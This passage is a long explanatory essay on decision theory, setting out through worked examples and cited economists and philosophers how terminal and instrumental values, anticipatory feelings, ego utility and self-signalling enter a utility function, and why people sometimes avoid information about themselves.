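Feeling intelligent can contribute to the student's life by being part of a good life, without causing anything further. This holds even if, as one might object, she wants the feeling for her own sake and not for the feeling's. The blog post *Three (or Four) Distinctions in Goodness* (2009) distinguishes things of ultimate concern, for whose sake we have a reason to act, from things that contribute value to something larger. By that standard, the student is of ultimate concern, and the feeling contributes to her life. Korsgaard (2025), in *Natural History of the Good Selections*, likewise argues that whatever is good must be good for someone.

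Mill relied on this difference between a part and a cause in *Utilitarianism* (1863). He held that happiness is the only thing people desire as an end, so he had to explain why they also seem to desire music, health and virtue for their own sake. He answered that these are ingredients of happiness and not merely ways of getting it. A theorist can accept this and still use an ordinary table. She can assign utility to the student's happiness as a whole, or to feeling intelligent and the other ingredients separately, provided she doesn't count the feeling twice.

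Mill also thought that a means can become an end. People first want money only for what it will buy, but they come to associate it so closely with those things that many want it for itself, and may want it more as their desire to spend it fades. Mill said much the same of power and fame, though he allowed that these also bring some immediate pleasure. The diner's wish to look independent could have developed this way. Perhaps people once took her more seriously when she made up her own mind, and she now enjoys looking independent even when it doesn't affect how much anyone respects her.

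In the chapter *Hedonism* of *Principia Ethica*, G. E. Moore objected that Mill contradicted himself by arguing that pleasure is the only desirable thing because it is the only thing people desire, and then admitting that they desire money and virtue. This is a serious objection to Mill's claim that happiness is the sole end, but it doesn't affect his observation that people come to want things for their own sake that they first wanted as means. A utility function can include money or fame whether or not they are parts of happiness.

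### Evolution, learning and aims

How the diner acquired her wish is a separate matter from what she wants now. When someone calls a preference "really instrumental", the claim may be about any of three things:

- Evolution: the trait helped the person's ancestors to survive and have children.
- Learning: the feeling affects what she does next time. A child who feels proud of solving a puzzle is more likely to try another, and so gets better at puzzles.
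- Choice: she wants the thing because of what she expects it to lead to.

Only the claim about choice determines whether the thing is an outcome in the diner's table. All three claims could be true of her, or only some. A reputation for independence may have won her ancestors allies, and her parents may have praised her for making up her own mind. But we couldn't tell from either history whether she is thinking about allies or praise when she orders.

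*Terminal Values and Instrumental Values* uses an example to show why a desire's evolutionary function can't settle whether we want something for its own sake. A creature that cares only about how many descendants it has doesn't need a separate desire for food, because it can work out that it will have no descendants if it starves. A creature that simply likes food will eat too. Eating keeps both alive to reproduce, but only the second creature wants food for its own sake. People seem more like the second creature. Someone who puts a calorie-free sweetener in her coffee gets the taste without the calories that presumably made a sweet tooth useful, and she doesn't feel cheated.

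If anything, an evolutionary benefit may make it more likely that we want something for its own sake, since ancestors who had to work out the benefit for themselves might have missed it. Similarly, the child with the puzzle may want only to solve it, even if she learns a lot by doing so. Researchers disagree about the purpose of boredom, but the viewer who leaves a film she has already seen needn't be pursuing that purpose.

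### Holding the effects fixed

We can test whether someone wants a state, such as looking independent, for its own sake by asking whether she would still prefer to have it if everything that followed were the same either way. The most she would give up for it under that condition measures how much she wants it for its own sake.

The injection fails this test for the man who gives his sister penicillin, because he wouldn't pay for it if she would recover just as well without it. The test also deals with a puzzle in *Terminal Values and Instrumental Values*. The man would let his sister die if saving her meant that a black hole swallowed the Earth, so he wants her to live only on certain conditions, which may seem to make her life a mere means. His refusal doesn't show whether he wants her to live for its own sake, because his two options also differ in what happens to everyone else.

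Suppose the diner is at a shared table in a foreign town, among strangers she will never meet again. The man next to her orders her favourite dish. He and the others are about to move to another room, so her order can't affect how they treat her during the meal. If she still orders the dish she likes less, she is giving up a dinner worth, say, £8 more to her for some reason other than later benefits. She may want the strangers to think well of her, or she may want to think well of herself. This version of the test doesn't separate these two motives.

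If she orders her favourite, the result is harder to interpret. She may have wanted her friend to see her as independent only for what that would bring, or she may care about her friend's opinion for its own sake and not care what strangers think. A better test would keep the friend and remove the consequences, for example by supposing that the friend is emigrating in the morning and they will never speak again. The student's refusal of free and useful information allows a clearer test.

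### How the test can mislead

The diner may order the second-best dish among strangers because she always does. Mill distinguished will from desire, and thought that will begins in desire but can become habit, so that people keep doing things they no longer want for their own sake. Sometimes they notice only afterwards, and sometimes they act knowingly but would, on reflection, prefer not to. A habit of looking independent could therefore keep the diner from a good dinner long after it stopped serving any purpose. This is hard to distinguish from Mill's other case, in which the old means has become an end, because in both she carries on without the original benefits. But Mill says that someone who wants a thing for itself is happy to have it and unhappy to miss it. If the diner feels only mild annoyance at her dinner, habit is the better explanation.

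People also imagine effects that they were told to ignore. In one story used in psychology experiments, an adult brother and sister on holiday abroad have sex, with contraception, and it does them no harm. Most participants condemn them, and many continue to do so after the experimenter has rejected every reason they offer. *The curious tale of Julie and Mark* (Royzman, Kim and Leeman, 2015) reports three studies in which participants tended not to believe that the act was harmless. After allowing for participants' beliefs and standards of judgement, it puts the rate of condemnation without a reason at about zero. The condemnation therefore may not be an objection to the act regardless of its effects. The diner may likewise accept that she'll never see the strangers again and still suspect that one of them knows someone at her office. We would have to ask her what she believed before concluding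 that she wanted their good opinion for its own sake.

Finally, she may want to look independent both for itself and for its effects. Langton sees nothing to stop someone from valuing a thing in several ways at once. Suppose the diner would give up £12 worth of dinner to look independent in front of a friend she sees every week, and £3 worth in front of one who is emigrating. We can't infer that £3 is for the look itself and £9 is for its effects, because the first value may depend on the second. Korsgaard says that we wouldn't care about coats if we didn't respond to cold as we do, although people now want mink coats as ends. In the same way, the diner might value looking independent for itself only while it is also useful to her. If we removed all its effects, she would stop giving up the better dinner, and we would wrongly conclude that she had only ever wanted to look independent as a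 means. We can avoid this mistake by making the good effects certain whichever dish she orders. If her friend will go on asking for her advice either way, and she still gives up the better dinner to look independent, she isn't doing it to keep the friend's trust in her advice.

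## Can a state of mind be an outcome like any other?

The student who skips the ability test may want to be intelligent, to feel intelligent, or both. Suppose she faces two possible futures with the same marks and prospects. In one she is very intelligent but believes she is mediocre, and in the other she is mediocre but believes she is very intelligent. She will prefer the first if she cares only about being intelligent, and the second if she cares only about feeling intelligent. If she cares about both, she might give 6 points to being intelligent and 4 to feeling intelligent. She would then prefer the first future but still have a reason to protect her belief that she is intelligent.

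### The argument that only experience counts

*The Domain of Your Utility Function* (de Blanc, 2009) describes and rejects an argument that nobody can really prefer the first future. According to the argument, the outside world affects a person's decisions only through her mind, so once we know her state of mind, knowing more about the world doesn't help us predict what she will choose. Her utility function must therefore apply to states of mind, and she can compare futures only by how she expects to experience them. If she says she would die to save other people, a defender of the argument replies that she must expect a moment of satisfaction great enough to outweigh the rest of her life.

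De Blanc doubts that anyone could feel a lifetime's satisfaction in a few moments. Commenters on the post suggest other explanations the defender could use. The person making the sacrifice may already enjoy thinking of herself as someone who would do it, and losing that self-image might seem worse to her than dying. Or she might feel guilty for years if she let the others die. These explanations may be true of some people, but they don't show that everyone must have such a motive.

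The main objection is that the argument confuses the mind that makes the choice with the future mind that it imagines. When someone plans, she imagines the futures that each act might lead to. She can score each future by the pleasure and pain she would feel, or by how many people are alive, or by how many of them have ice cream cones. She does the scoring in her mind, but what she scores needn't be a state of her mind. Her preferences can obey von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms either way. In *A cause of preference is not an object of preference*, Broome (1993) criticises welfare economists for a similar error. Hunger, for example, may cause someone to want soup, but it doesn't follow that she wants to be hungry.

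Another commenter objects that people know the world only through their senses, so a utility function can take only sense data as its input. This seems to be a point about evidence. A doctor may have only the readings on a monitor, but she uses them to find out whether her patient is alive, and she wants the patient to live.

Another comment describes a woman whose best friend is dying. Pill A will cure him but leave her convinced for life that he died. Pill B will let him die but leave her convinced that he is alive and well on another planet, and she will occasionally hallucinate pleasant conversations with him. Pill B will give her better experiences, yet the commenter expects people to choose Pill A. The philosopher Robert Nozick made the same point in 1974 with his "experience machine", which would give people any experiences they liked. He thought we would refuse to plug in because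 we want to do things and be a certain kind of person, not just feel as if we had. People could also refuse for other reasons, such as distrust of the machine. But if someone would choose Pill A even when sure of its effects, their utilities do not depend only on what they expect to experience.

### When satisfaction depends on desire

Feelings are therefore not the only things that can have utility. They can still be among them, as the student's case requires, but Kusser and Spohn (1992), in *The Utility of Pleasure is a Pain for Decision Theory*, argue that this is enough to cause trouble. They call a thing's terminal value its intrinsic utility and its instrumental value its extrinsic utility. If an event A may lead to satisfaction, the usual theory calculates its value like this:

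- Extrinsic utility of A = (chance of satisfaction, given A) × (utility of satisfaction) + (chance of no satisfaction, given A) × (utility of no satisfaction)
- Total utility of A = intrinsic utility of A + extrinsic utility of A

A planner calculates the total utility of each act open to her by working backwards from the final effects. At each step, she must already have every number the calculation requires.

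Satisfaction is hard to treat like any other outcome because it often depends on how much someone wanted what happened. Kusser and Spohn describe two men watching the Broncos score the first touchdown of a Super Bowl. One is delighted and the other gets nervous, because only the first wants the Broncos to win. They also describe a woman who was miserable when she became pregnant two years ago and is happy to be pregnant now, because this time she wanted a baby. To work out the total utility of being pregnant, she needs to know how likely it is to make her happy. That depends on how much she wants it, which is the total utility she was trying to work out.

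The calculation avoids this circle if the event "screens off" the desire, meaning that once we know whether the event has happened, learning how much the person valued it doesn't change the probability of its effects. External outcomes normally meet this condition. The walker's wish to stay dry affects whether she gets wet only by leading her to take the umbrella, so once she has it with her, the strength of the wish makes no further difference to whether she gets wet. But the wish might also affect how pleased she is to arrive dry. The umbrella doesn't screen off that influence, because one state of her mind affects another directly rather than through anything she does. Similarly, the men watching football can't affect the game, but their desires still affect how they feel about it.

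Suppose a school-leaver is deciding whether to become a teacher. She cares about teaching only because she might find it satisfying, and satisfaction is worth 10 to her. It has a probability of 0.8 if she values becoming a teacher above 5, and 0.2 otherwise. The value she starts from then determines the value she calculates:

| Value she starts from | Chance of satisfaction | Value she calculates |
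|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.8 | 8 |
| 6 | 0.8 | 8 |
| 5 | 0.2 | 2 |
| 2 | 0.2 | 2 |

Only the values 8 and 2 are self-consistent. Compared with an office job that is worth 5 to her however she feels about it, teaching is the better choice if she values it at 8 and the worse choice if she values it at 2. The calculation therefore doesn't determine which job she should take.

Averaging over the possibilities doesn't solve her problem. If she thinks she is equally likely to value teaching at 8 or at 2, her chance of satisfaction is 0.5, which makes teaching worth 5. But she had ruled out valuing it at 5, and at that value her chance of satisfaction is only 0.2. For this reason, Kusser and Spohn call the idea of assigning probabilities to one's own present utilities self-defeating.

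### Attempts to avoid the circle

The circle can arise when someone wants even one feeling for its own sake, including when she also cares about her friends and her country. So it isn't just an old objection to hedonism, the view that people want only pleasure. But it doesn't arise in every case involving feelings. Someone who tries an exotic dish and dislikes it can lower her estimate of how much she would enjoy it again, provided that wanting the dish doesn't affect how it tastes.

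Kusser and Spohn point out that someone may want a profession entirely for the satisfaction and earnings it brings, and still find it more satisfying the more she wants it. So desires that aren't intrinsic can also affect satisfaction. If only intrinsic desires did, there would be no circle, because the planner has her intrinsic utilities from the start.

Redefining the terms doesn't help either. If utility means expected satisfaction, the school-leaver has to know how much satisfaction she expects before she can work out how much to expect. Defining satisfaction as getting what one wanted avoids this circularity, but it rules out the common experience of getting what one wanted and feeling let down.

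It may also sound incoherent to say that a person enjoys something because she wants it, when she says she wants it because she enjoys it. Kusser and Spohn reply that both can be true, since the first "because" gives a cause of her enjoyment and the second gives a reason for her desire. But they conclude that this kind of reason doesn't work the way the standard calculation assumes.

### Values that confirm themselves

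Their partial solution is to accept only self-confirming values. In the teaching example, x must equal 10 times the chance that someone who values teaching at x will be satisfied. If several values meet this condition, the school-leaver could choose the highest, since it brings the most expected satisfaction. She would then settle on 8 and become a teacher.

Kusser and Spohn doubt that anyone could deliberate in this way, because people seldom know the probabilities. Someone who has never done any free climbing has little idea how satisfying it would be, and even less how satisfying it would be if she badly wanted to be a climber. People also can't usually adopt a desire just because they have calculated that it would be best to have it. If the school-leaver values teaching at 2, knowing that a value of 8 would also confirm itself won't make her keen to teach.

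They think the equation works better as an account of learning. When the thrill of rock 'n' roll fades, a fan's desire for it no longer matches the satisfaction she gets. She has a reason to want it less, or perhaps to learn to enjoy it differently, but the theory doesn't specify what she should want instead. It still adds something to the standard theory, under which no intrinsic desire can be called irrational, because a person can now criticise her own desires if they don't match the satisfaction they bring.

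Broome (1994) replies in *The mutual determination of wants and benefits* that decision theory can easily cope with the circle. In the teaching example, one way to try this is to treat the school-leaver's keenness as a fact about her, like the weather, and include it in the states. Teaching is worth 8 to her if she is keen and 2 if she isn't, so she only has to notice whether she is keen. This works if the keenness that makes teaching satisfying is a feeling she can observe before she calculates what teaching is worth, but not if it results from that calculation. Kusser and Spohn think that the woman's desire for a baby does partly result from such a calculation, because it includes her desire for the satisfaction the baby will bring. The circle therefore seems to be serious only when a person's calculation of what something is worth also affects how much she enjoys it.

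In *Transformative experience and decision theory*, Pettigrew applies a similar method to a related problem, which the philosopher L. A. Paul raised in 2014. Someone who has never been a parent can't know what it would be like, and so doesn't know its utility. Pettigrew includes her possible utility functions in the states of the world and gives them probabilities based on what other people report. If 70 per cent of parents in a survey of people like her assign parenthood a utility of 10 and 30 per cent assign it –10, its expected utility for her is 0.7 × 10 – 0.3 × 10 = 4. Paul objects that a decision based on other people's reports isn't authentically one's own. Pettigrew answers that the survey is evidence about her own utilities. If she found out that those parents were unlike her in every other respect, she would stop relying on their reports.

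A survey of keen and reluctant climbers could likewise supply some of the probabilities that Kusser and Spohn thought unavailable. It wouldn't settle whether the school-leaver should value teaching at 8 or at 2. In Pettigrew's survey example, the person doesn't know her utilities, but they don't change with the result of her calculation. Paul also raises the problem that becoming a parent may change what a person values. Pettigrew suggests a weighted sum of her present and future utilities, but leaves open how much weight the future ones should get. If she gives them very little, she may reject a life she would have come to love.

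### Aiming at the feeling itself

Kusser and Spohn present their argument as a modern form of one that the English clergyman Joseph Butler made in 1729. Butler held that happiness consists in enjoying the objects of our appetites, so people must want things other than happiness before they can enjoy getting them. Without those desires, he wrote, self-love would have "absolutely nothing at all to employ itself about", except avoiding pain. Similarly, a person can't choose a profession just by asking which would satisfy her most, because the answer depends on which ones she already wants.

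Butler's argument seems right about the student. She can enjoy feeling intelligent only if she cares about being intelligent, just as a touchdown pleases only someone who wants that team to win. But her desire for the feeling may still be terminal, because she doesn't want the pleasure as a means to being intelligent, even though she wouldn't feel it if she didn't want to be intelligent. The argument seems less convincing for simple pleasures, since someone who has never tasted chocolate may enjoy her first piece without having wanted any.

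Sometimes wanting a state makes it harder to reach. Kusser and Spohn mention things that satisfy people only if they don't try to bring them about, and refer to Jon Elster's 1983 book *Sour Grapes*. Elster called these "states that are essentially by-products", which may come about when a person is doing something else but tend not to when the person aims at them.

Suppose we reverse the teaching example, so that the chance of satisfaction is 0.2 if she values teaching above 5 and 0.8 otherwise. No value is now consistent, because any value above 5 makes teaching worth 2 and any other value makes it worth 8. There is a consistent value if the chance of satisfaction instead falls linearly, from 0.8 when she values teaching at 0 to 0.2 when she values it at 10. If she values teaching at 5, the chance is 0.5, which makes teaching worth 5.

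Being spontaneous is a good test of Elster's idea. A dinner guest who decides to make a spontaneous remark, thinks of one and waits for the right moment has made a planned remark. Spontaneity can still be an outcome. She could give it a utility of 10 and estimate that she has a 0.1 chance of achieving it by trying to be spontaneous and a 0.6 chance by sitting next to an old friend. She should sit next to her friend. But if she sits there in order to be spontaneous and keeps checking whether it is working, her chance is lower than 0.6 because of why she chose the seat, so the act no longer screens off her desire from the outcome. She would do better to choose the seat and then forget why she chose it.

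Independence is less clear, because there are several kinds. A person can become financially independent by aiming to earn her own living. Independence of judgement is harder to aim at directly. If a diner avoids the dish she likes best whenever her friend orders it, she is letting her friend decide her dinner as much as a diner who copies. She would be more independent if she chose before her friend spoke and kept to her choice. She can, however, look independent on purpose, as long as her friend doesn't guess why she switched.

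### Feelings as prizes

Caplin and Leahy (2001), in *Psychological Expected Utility Theory and Anticipatory Feelings*, try to build feelings into the theory more systematically. They treat mental states, such as the hope or anxiety people feel before they know a result, as prizes in a lottery, just like money. In their two-period model, a person's utility in the first period depends on what happens then and on what she believes about the second. She still maximises expected utility, but over a wider range of outcomes.

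Caplin and Leahy show that such feelings can make a person's choices inconsistent over time. Suppose an investor must choose on Friday between a bond with a utility of 10 and shares with an expected utility of 12. If she expects to buy the shares, she will worry all week, which lowers her utility by 4. On Monday she therefore prefers a plan to buy the bond, worth 10, to a plan to buy the shares, worth 12 − 4 = 8. By Friday the worry is in the past, so she prefers the shares. If she foresees this on Monday, she will worry anyway and end up with 8. Her tastes haven't changed during the week, but one of the outcomes, a calm week, depended on what she expected to do. Caplin and Leahy also use an example from portfolio theory to show how anticipation might affect asset prices.

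This approach still has the kind of circularity that Kusser and Spohn found. The investor's feelings on Monday depend on what she expects to do on Friday, so a theorist has to find an expectation that matches what she will do. But the model makes this requirement explicit, and it uses a single method to represent anxiety, hope and other feelings about the future. The method also covers people's beliefs about their own ability, and in games it can be extended to other people's beliefs.

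### What choices of information can reveal

People often avoid information that might upset them. In a 1998 study by Lerman and colleagues, 46 per cent of people whose blood had been tested for genetic mutations that would make them susceptible to breast cancer declined the results. Eliaz and Spiegler (2006), in *Can anticipatory feelings explain anomalous choices of information sources?*, examine whether models like Caplin and Leahy's can explain such choices. They assume that people update their beliefs by Bayes' rule and that each resulting belief has a utility. A source of information is then a lottery over beliefs, and a person chooses the source with the highest expected utility. Eliaz and Spiegler show that these utilities can also include the benefit of acting on the information.

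Their first result is that people who want to believe opposite things can make exactly the same choices. Suppose two patients both think they have a 0.5 chance of being healthy, and their beliefs have these utilities:

| Patient | Certain she is ill | 0.5 chance of being healthy | Certain she is healthy |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0 | 6 | 10 |
| Second | 0 | –4 | –10 |

The first patient would most like to believe she is healthy, and the second would most like to believe she is ill. Both prefer not to know. For the first, a conclusive test has an expected utility of 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × 10 = 5, while not knowing has a utility of 6. For the second, the test has an expected utility of –5, while not knowing has a utility of –4.

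This happens because the second patient's utilities equal the first's minus 20 times her belief that she is healthy. Under Bayes' rule, a person's possible beliefs after a test must average out to her belief before it. The subtraction therefore lowers her utility by 10 on average whether or not she has the test, so it can't affect her choice. Nor can it affect her choice about any other test, whatever her starting belief. If our student skips an ability test, then on this model her choice shows only that she prefers her present belief to a gamble between the beliefs she might end up with. We can't infer from that choice alone that she would rather believe she is intelligent than believe she isn't.

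The second result is that the model can't produce a patient who wants accurate tests when he is fairly sure he is healthy but avoids them when he is fairly sure he is ill, even though this seems a natural way for an anxious person to behave. By the first result, we can adjust his utilities so that being certain he is healthy and being certain he is ill are both worth 0, without changing any of his choices. A conclusive test is then always worth 0, because it leaves him certain one way or the other.

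Suppose he thinks he has a 0.9 chance of being healthy and prefers the conclusive test to any other. One alternative flags everyone who is ill and one in nine of those who are healthy, so it has a 0.8 chance of clearing him completely and a 0.2 chance of leaving him with even odds of being healthy. His preference for the conclusive test means that believing he has even odds can't be worth more than 0. The same reasoning applies to any lower probability of being healthy, using a test that flags fewer healthy people. So when he is fairly sure he is ill, keeping that belief can't be worth more than 0, and he has no reason to avoid the conclusive test.

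Eliaz and Spiegler also consider a doctoral student who suspects that her thesis is weak. She prefers a lenient adviser, who sometimes praises weak work, to an objective one, and an objective one to a tough one, who sometimes criticises good work. No single utility function over beliefs gives this ranking for every student who thinks her thesis is more likely weak than strong, even if the advisers are only slightly biased. The lenient adviser praises more often, but the student knows he is lenient, so his praise reassures her less.

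The model can explain someone who avoids information regardless of her starting belief. It fails when her attitude to full information depends on that belief or on the direction of an adviser's bias. Caplin (2011), in *From Psychological to Perceptual Expected Utility Theory*, describes becoming "obsessed with testability" while working out how to include psychological forces in economics.

Eliaz and Spiegler suggest three ways to change the model, rather than concluding that people are indifferent to what they believe. The model could drop expected utility, let a person's feelings depend on her earlier beliefs as well as her current ones, or drop the assumption that she updates her beliefs by Bayes' rule. They favour the third. A student who took every verdict at face value would feel good about her thesis most often with a lenient adviser, less often with an objective one, and least often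 with a tough one, so she would rank the advisers in the order that the original model could not explain.

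## Feeling intelligent

The student who skips her ability test would enjoy a good result and be hurt by a bad one. Suppose we describe her self-image by p, the probability she gives to having high ability, and let v(p) be the utility of holding that belief. For now, we ignore any other benefits of the test, such as helping her choose courses.

She starts at p = 0.6, and the test reveals the truth. If she skips it, she keeps her present belief, which is worth v(0.6). If she takes it, she has a 0.6 chance of ending up certain that she has high ability and a 0.4 chance of ending up certain that she doesn't. Her choice depends on the shape of v:

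| Utility of the belief | Skip the test | Take the test | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| √p | √0.6 ≈ 0.775 | 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.6 | skip |
| p | 0.6 | 0.6 | indifferent |
| p² | 0.36 | 0.6 | take |

In every row she prefers being sure of her ability to being unsure, and certainty is worth 1. The rows differ in how much she enjoys a belief in between. With √p, being 60 per cent confident gives her more than three-quarters of the pleasure of certainty, so she has more to lose from the test than to gain. With p², she gets most of the pleasure only when she is close to certain, so at 60 per cent she has little to lose.

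A student can therefore care a great deal about feeling intelligent and still take every test. She remains indifferent even if we multiply the utilities in the middle row by a thousand, so taking a test doesn't reveal that she has no preference about what to believe. Eliaz and Spiegler showed that avoiding a test doesn't reveal which belief a person would like to hold.

### Why a test can't be expected to raise her belief

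In the table, we assume that her belief after the test will on average equal her belief before it. Imagine 100 students in her position, of whom 60 have high ability, and a less reliable test that gives each of them the right result three times in four. Of the 60 able students, 45 pass and 15 fail. Of the other 40, 10 pass and 30 fail. A student who passes is one of 55, of whom 45 are able, so she should be 82 per cent confident that she has high ability. A student who fails is one of 45, of whom 15 are able, so she should be 33 per cent confident. The average belief across all 100 students is still 60 per cent.

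The average has to come out this way because the test only sorts the 60 able students into two groups and can't change how many there are. A more accurate test would sort them better, but the average would be the same. If our student expected a test to leave her more confident on average, she would already have a reason to be more confident.

A test spreads her possible beliefs out around the one she has now. By Jensen's inequality, this lowers her average utility if v flattens as it rises, like √p, and raises it if v gets steeper, like p². The effect of the spread also explains why vague feedback is easier to bear. With √p, the less reliable test gives her an average utility of 0.55 × √0.82 + 0.45 × √0.33, or about 0.757, which is slightly below the 0.775 she gets from skipping it.

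### Refusing free information

The test can also help her choose a course. Suppose a hard course is worth 10 to her if she has high ability and 0 if she doesn't, while an easy course is worth 5 either way. Without the test she takes the hard course, which is worth 0.6 × 10 = 6. With the test she takes whichever course suits her, which is worth 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 5 = 8, so the test is worth 2 points to her.

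A free test might not help her choose a course, but it couldn't make her choice worse on average, because she could always ignore the result and take the hard course as before, which would still be worth 6. Anyone who values an accurate belief only for the decisions it improves will therefore never pay to avoid a free result. If the student does pay, her belief must matter to her in some other way.

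Suppose her self-image is worth 20√p, on the same scale as the courses. Skipping the test is worth 6 + 15.5 = 21.5, and taking it is worth 8 + 12 = 20. She skips it, and would give up as much as 1.5 points to avoid learning the result. If her self-image were worth only 10√p, she would take the test, because the better choice of course would outweigh the risk to her confidence.

This can detect a terminal concern with self-image, but it can also produce false positives. If her classmates will see her result, she may refuse the test because of what they would think of her. She may also perform worse in exams when she lacks confidence, so bad news would lower her marks whatever course she chose. And she may expect bad news to make her give up when she shouldn't.

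### Pleasure, persuasion and motivation

The economists Bénabou and Tirole (2002), in *Self-Confidence and Personal Motivation*, give three reasons why someone might prefer a flattering view of herself to an accurate one. She may enjoy thinking well of herself, she may find it easier to convince other people of her ability if she believes in it too, or confidence may help her start difficult projects and keep going. Only the first reason makes feeling intelligent an outcome she wants for its own sake. Bénabou and Tirole think the three can work together, but they concentrate on motivation because it explains more, including why people like to have confident colleagues and put effort into keeping up their morale.

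Their theory of motivation depends on a problem of self-control. Suppose that during term a student must decide whether to revise for an exam. Revising takes 30 points of effort, passing is worth 100 points, and she can't pass without revising. In the summer, when both the effort and the exam lie ahead, she gives both full weight, so she would want to revise if her chance of passing were above 0.3. But when term comes, the effort is immediate and she counts the later benefit at only 60 per cent of its value. She will then revise only if her chance is above 0.5.

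In the summer she can take a test that will tell her how likely she is to pass if she revises. She thinks the chance is equally likely to be 0.9 or 0.4. If she doesn't take the test, she will put her chance at 0.65 and revise, for an expected gain of 65 − 30 = 35. If she takes it and learns that her chance is 0.9, she will revise and gain 60. If she learns that it is 0.4, she will give up, although in the summer she thinks that revising would be worth 10. Her expected gain with the test is therefore 30, compared with 35 without it, so she is better off not taking it.

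If the lower chance is 0.2 instead of 0.4, the advice reverses and she should take the test. Without it she still revises, but her expected gain is only 55 − 30 = 25. With it she still gains 30 on average, because she gives up if she learns that her chance is 0.2. Giving up is now the right choice, so the test saves her from wasting effort. Bénabou and Tirole show that this trade-off between staying motivated and avoiding overconfidence disappears if she has no self-control problem. Free information then never harms her.

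People sometimes go further than refusing a test and sabotage their own performance. In experiments that Bénabou and Tirole describe, people whose confidence was fragile chose to take a performance-impairing drug before an intelligence test. A low score is then weak evidence about their ability, since the drug might explain it. If outcomes are understood narrowly, this choice looks absurd, because the drug can only lower the score. It makes sense if the person is protecting a belief about their own ability. But people seem to handicap themselves more when others are watching, so some of them may be protecting their reputations.

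### Ego utility

Köszegi (2006), in *Ego Utility, Overconfidence, and Task Choice*, models people who enjoy believing they are able. He calls this pleasure "ego utility" and adds it to the utility of money. In his example, an employee in a record shop could open her own shop, which would pay only if she had enough talent for business. She gets one unit of ego utility if she believes she is good enough and none if she believes she isn't. She revises her beliefs by Bayes' rule and maximises expected utility, as in Caplin and Leahy's theory.

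Köszegi found that too many people will come to believe they are good enough, even if they all reason correctly. Suppose 200 employees each think they have a 50 per cent chance of being good enough to run a shop, and half of them are. Each can get free advice that is right three times in four. Half hear good news, become 75 per cent confident, and stop asking in case they hear something worse. The other 100 hear bad news and, with no good opinion of themselves to protect, keep asking until they know the truth. Of these, 25 learn that they are good enough. At the end, 125 people believe they could run a shop, but only 100 of them could.

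Their average confidence is still (100 × 0.75 + 25 × 1 + 75 × 0) / 200 = 0.5, as Bayes' rule requires. The bias appears only when we count how many people are on the favorable side of the line. For the same reason, an employee would rather receive information in small pieces, so that she can stop when she likes what she has heard.

People don't always act on a flattering belief about themselves. An employee who thinks she probably has the talent to run a shop may never open one if that is the only way to find out. Köszegi compares her to someone who boasts about a skill and criticises other people's performance but backs out when asked to demonstrate. The more her self-image matters to her, the less likely she is to try. But if she has already opened a shop and it has done badly, she may keep it going at an expected loss, because a good year would restore her opinion of herself.

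These claims could turn out to be false, which matters if the broad reading of "outcome" is to explain anything. Raising all the sums of money at stake in the same proportion wouldn't change the choices of a risk-neutral person who cared only about money. But someone with ego utility should generally become more willing to open a shop if that is the only way to test her talent, since avoiding the test to protect her self-image now costs her more. If she would learn just as much about her talent whether or not she opened the shop, she should become less willing, because higher stakes give her a reason to seek an accurate opinion of herself beforehand.

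The predictions depend on the shape of ego utility as well as its existence. Köszegi notes that if ego utility were linear, the employee would collect all the free information she could and make the same financial choices as someone without an ego. The distortions require a nonlinear shape, which he ties to the choice at hand by assuming that people like to think they are good enough for the more ambitious option. That assumption is plausible for shopkeepers, but someone whose ability affects many decisions may not care about a different threshold for each one.

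### Learning from one's own choices

People also learn about themselves from what they choose. Ronit Bodner and Drazen Prelec's theory of "self-signalling" separates the value of what an act causes from the value of what it reveals to the person about herself. Someone on a diet who goes to bed hungry dislikes the hunger but may enjoy the evidence of her willpower. A student may take a difficult book on a train journey because reading it would suggest to her that she is an intellectual, even though choosing the book doesn't make her one.

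How much can she learn from a choice that she made for this reason? Suppose that 40 out of 100 students are intellectuals, who would pick the difficult book anyway, and the other 60 would enjoy a thriller 1.5 points more. No student can tell by introspection which kind she is, though her tastes still influence her choices. Each student values being certain that she is an intellectual at 5 points, and values a less confident belief proportionally less.

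If only the intellectuals chose the difficult book, anyone else could gain 5 points of self-image by choosing it too, and would lose only 1.5 points by doing so. So everyone chooses it, and the choice is no evidence of being an intellectual. A student who took her own choice at face value would feel more intelligent, but one who understands that everyone makes the same choice stays at her original 40 per cent, which is worth 2 points. She still doesn't switch to the thriller, because that would show that she wasn't an intellectual and reduce her self-image to 0. As a result, sixty students read a book they don't much like in order to keep the belief they started with.

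Self-signalling can also remove the benefit of skipping a test. If our student notices that she is avoiding the test, she may suspect that she has doubts she hasn't admitted to herself. With √p, taking the test is worth 0.6, the same as believing she has a 0.36 chance of high ability. If skipping would lower her confidence from 0.6 to below 0.36, she should take the test. Köszegi's employees don't have this problem. They decide whether to stop asking based on news they already have, so they learn nothing more from deciding to stop.

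A student who fails the test may later forget that she failed. Bénabou and Tirole cite evidence that people tend to remember their successes better than their failures, and they treat forgetting as something a person can partly control, for example by dwelling on praise and avoiding reminders of criticism. They also assume that she knows she does this. Suppose she always remembers a pass but forgets half of her failures and then believes she passed. Of 100 students like her, 60 passed, 20 failed and remember it, and 20 failed and think they passed. If she remembers passing, she should therefore be only 75 per cent confident that she did, even if she really passed. If she forgot every failure, she would always remember passing, so she should be only 60 per cent confident, as though she had never taken the test.

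Bénabou and Tirole find that several habits of memory, from honesty to systematic denial, can sustain themselves. Someone who knows she usually denies bad news gets little reassurance from remembering good news, which may make it harder for her to change. Charles Darwin kept himself honest by writing down any fact that went against his results as soon as he found it, because he had noticed that he forgot such facts more easily than favourable ones.

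### How students take news about their intelligence

Surveys in which most people rate themselves above average don't show that anyone is protecting her self-image. In one survey, 88 per cent of American drivers considered themselves safer than the median driver. But suppose 50 of 100 drivers are safe, and 20 of the 50 unsafe ones have accidents. The other 80 drivers know only that they have had no accident. Since 50 of those 80 are safe, each should think she has a 62.5 per cent chance of being safe. So 80 of the 100 drivers reasonably believe that they are probably safer than average.

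Mobius, Niederle and colleagues (2011), in *Managing Self-Confidence*, avoided this difficulty by tracking how students' beliefs changed. The students had four minutes to answer up to 30 questions in an online IQ quiz, and then estimated the probability that they had scored in the top half. They received four reports on whether they had, each right 75 per cent of the time, and gave a new estimate after each. To encourage honest answers from students whether or not they liked taking risks, the experimenters asked each one what chance of winning $3 she would consider as good as a bet that paid $3 if she was in the top half.

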